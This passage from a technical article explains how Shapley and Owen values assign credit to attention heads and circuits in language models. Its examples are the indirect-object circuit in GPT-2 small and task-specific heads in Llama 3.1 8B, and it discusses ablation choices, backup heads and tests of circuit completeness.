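In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) treat these three inputs as players. A present input comes from the original prompt and an absent one from an altered prompt. The contribution function measures how strongly the head's output points in the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one. Each head has only eight coalitions, so they can compute exact Shapley values.

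For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the query gets most of the credit in name-mover heads. This fits the earlier finding that S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries. In the S-inhibition heads, the key gets most of the credit, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the values mattered most.

Wang and colleagues changed the signals that reach the S-inhibition heads and recorded the effect on the final answer, after the name movers had responded. Saurez and colleagues instead measured how directly a head's own output favours the answer. S-inhibition heads work mainly through the name movers, so the effect on the final answer is the better guide to their function.

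Grouping also affects credit within a head. The query and key jointly determine where the head attends, so an analyst might group them and leave the values separate. If all three inputs are necessary, this grouping raises the values' credit from 1/3 to 1/2, as in the earlier game with three necessary features.

Saurez and colleagues use the three shares to score edges, the connections from earlier components to each head. Scoring edges can identify heads that matter only through their effect on other heads. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits were on average 0.06 from the full model's performance, compared with 0.03 for two gradient-based methods. In OPT-1.3B the distance was 0.01, about the same as for those methods.

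### Similar activity and similar function

Heads are often correlated, as input columns are. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a weighted sum of a few other heads' activations can often reproduce a head's queries, keys and values. This holds for Llama 3.1 8B, Falcon 3 10B and OLMo 2 7B.

Correlated heads can't necessarily replace each other, because later components may use their outputs differently. Conversely, four of the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small behave unlike name movers until the name movers stop working. Clustering heads by their normal activity could therefore separate heads that belong together functionally.

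Testing which heads can replace each other requires joint ablations. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and Llama 3.1 8B has 523,776. Ablating pairs may not be enough, since Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 small only after ablating three heads at once.

The choice of ablation method matters here as much as the choice of masking method does for input features. Wang and colleagues found that setting heads to zero gave noisy results, so they replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. This keeps information about grammar but removes information about which name is repeated. As with the conditional expectation, the replacement fits the rest of the input.

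Zero ablation can distort the result through normalisation. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in the small model Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was greatest. The running state shrank on all of these tokens with zero ablation, on 98.75% with mean ablation, and on 90.66% when the replacement came from other text.

### When layers cut across circuits

A network's architecture provides a ready-made tree, with neurons or other small units grouped within heads and heads within layers. This tree often separates heads that work together. In GPT-2 small, for example, the name movers are split between layers 9 and 10. Layer 10 also contains a negative name mover and four backup name movers, so the layer's total combines heads that normally work against each other.

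Wang and colleagues use the example of two parallel circuits, either of which can do the task alone. Suppose one circuit needs head 1 in layer 9 and head 2 in layer 10, while the other needs only head 3, also in layer 10. The Owen values depend on the groups:

| Groups | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| By circuit: {1,2}, {3} | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| By layer: {1}, {2,3} | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

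Head 1 gets no credit when we group by layer, because layer 10 can do the task without layer 9, even though one of the two circuits cannot work without head 1. That result may be enough for an engineer who can remove only whole layers, but it is not enough for a researcher who wants to understand how the model does the task.

In many newer models, several heads in a layer share the same keys and values, which creates a level between single heads and whole layers. Bair and colleagues sometimes found more than one of a task's important heads in the same sharing group. These groups are a more plausible level for a tree than whole layers, but they still can't include heads from different layers.

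### Heads that belong to several circuits

Owen values require each player to belong to exactly one group. Circuits don't meet this requirement because they share heads. For example, induction heads pass on the position of the repeated name in the indirect-object task and help continue the sequence in repeated random text. Bair and colleagues also found "universal" heads that many tasks need. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a single head in layer 1 lowered accuracy by 81.3 points on maths and 63.4 on code.

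Albizuri and colleagues (2006) developed configuration values, which extend the Owen value to overlapping groups. None of the head studies discussed here uses them. An analyst using them would also have to decide what it means for a circuit to be absent. Suppose a maths circuit and a code circuit share one head, and each adds 1/2 to $v$. If the shared head stays on for the code circuit, ablating the maths circuit reduces $v$ by 1/2. If the shared head is ablated too, $v$ falls by the full 1, and the losses from ablating each circuit separately add up to 2.

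Smaller players reduce the overlap. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as 1.1% of all combinations of a head and a token position, because a head may play a role at one position and not at another. A head can even carry two separate signals at one position. The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its earlier position. Wang and colleagues inverted these signals separately, with the following effect on the logit difference:

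| | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original name signal | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Inverted name signal | 1.77 | −3.16 |

If we treat the two signals as players and an inverted signal as absent, position gets about 4.7 of the total 6.7 and the name gets 2.0. The interaction is only −0.39, so the signals contribute almost independently. Shapley values for whole heads would not show this division.

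### Circuits or fixed components?

The best argument for using circuits as players is that each circuit corresponds to a function. When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside their circuit, the logit difference was still 87% of the full model's. A score for "the heads that identify the indirect object" is easier to interpret than one for layer 10.

Researchers usually find circuits by looking for heads with large effects, so a circuit's high group Shapley value is partly a result of that selection. Among a thousand heads with no real effect, some will look important by chance, and a group of the highest scorers will look even more important.

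Testing a selected group of heads on new data guards against chance results. Bair and colleagues chose maths heads for Llama 3.1 8B using 100 grade-school problems. Removing them lowered accuracy by 40.6 points on the full set and by 60.2 points on a separate arithmetic test. The effect is real, but the group's high value is expected because its members were chosen for having the largest effects.

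Another option is to choose heads without measuring the effect of removing them. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, represent a concept as a direction in the model's activations and choose the 3 to 10 heads whose outputs are most similar to that direction. An ablation then tests the group more independently. But this rule can miss heads that act through other heads, as the S-inhibition heads do.

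Deciding where a circuit ends is also hard. Wang and colleagues compared their full circuit with a simpler one that leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was 0.46 below it.

We can calculate each circuit's Shapley value by treating it as one player and all other heads as the second. If the other heads alone achieve a logit difference of zero, the full circuit gets (3.10 + 3.56)/2 = 3.33, and the simpler one gets 3.51 or 3.61, depending on whether its logit difference is below or above the full model's. The less complete circuit therefore gets more credit, and we can't tell from its score that it lacks the backup heads.

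Wang and colleagues' completeness test is better at finding such gaps. It removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks whether the two still perform alike. Removing the name movers shows that the simpler circuit is incomplete, because the full model still has its backups. But even the 26-head circuit failed the hardest version of the test, which searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove. For some sets, the gap between circuit and model reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

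Single heads are the safer players for a first survey because the architecture defines them before any effect is measured. Their Shapley values can help researchers choose which heads to examine, provided the sampling includes coalitions with many heads missing. To test a proposed circuit, researchers then need to ablate the whole circuit together with possible backups, using data they did not use to choose it.
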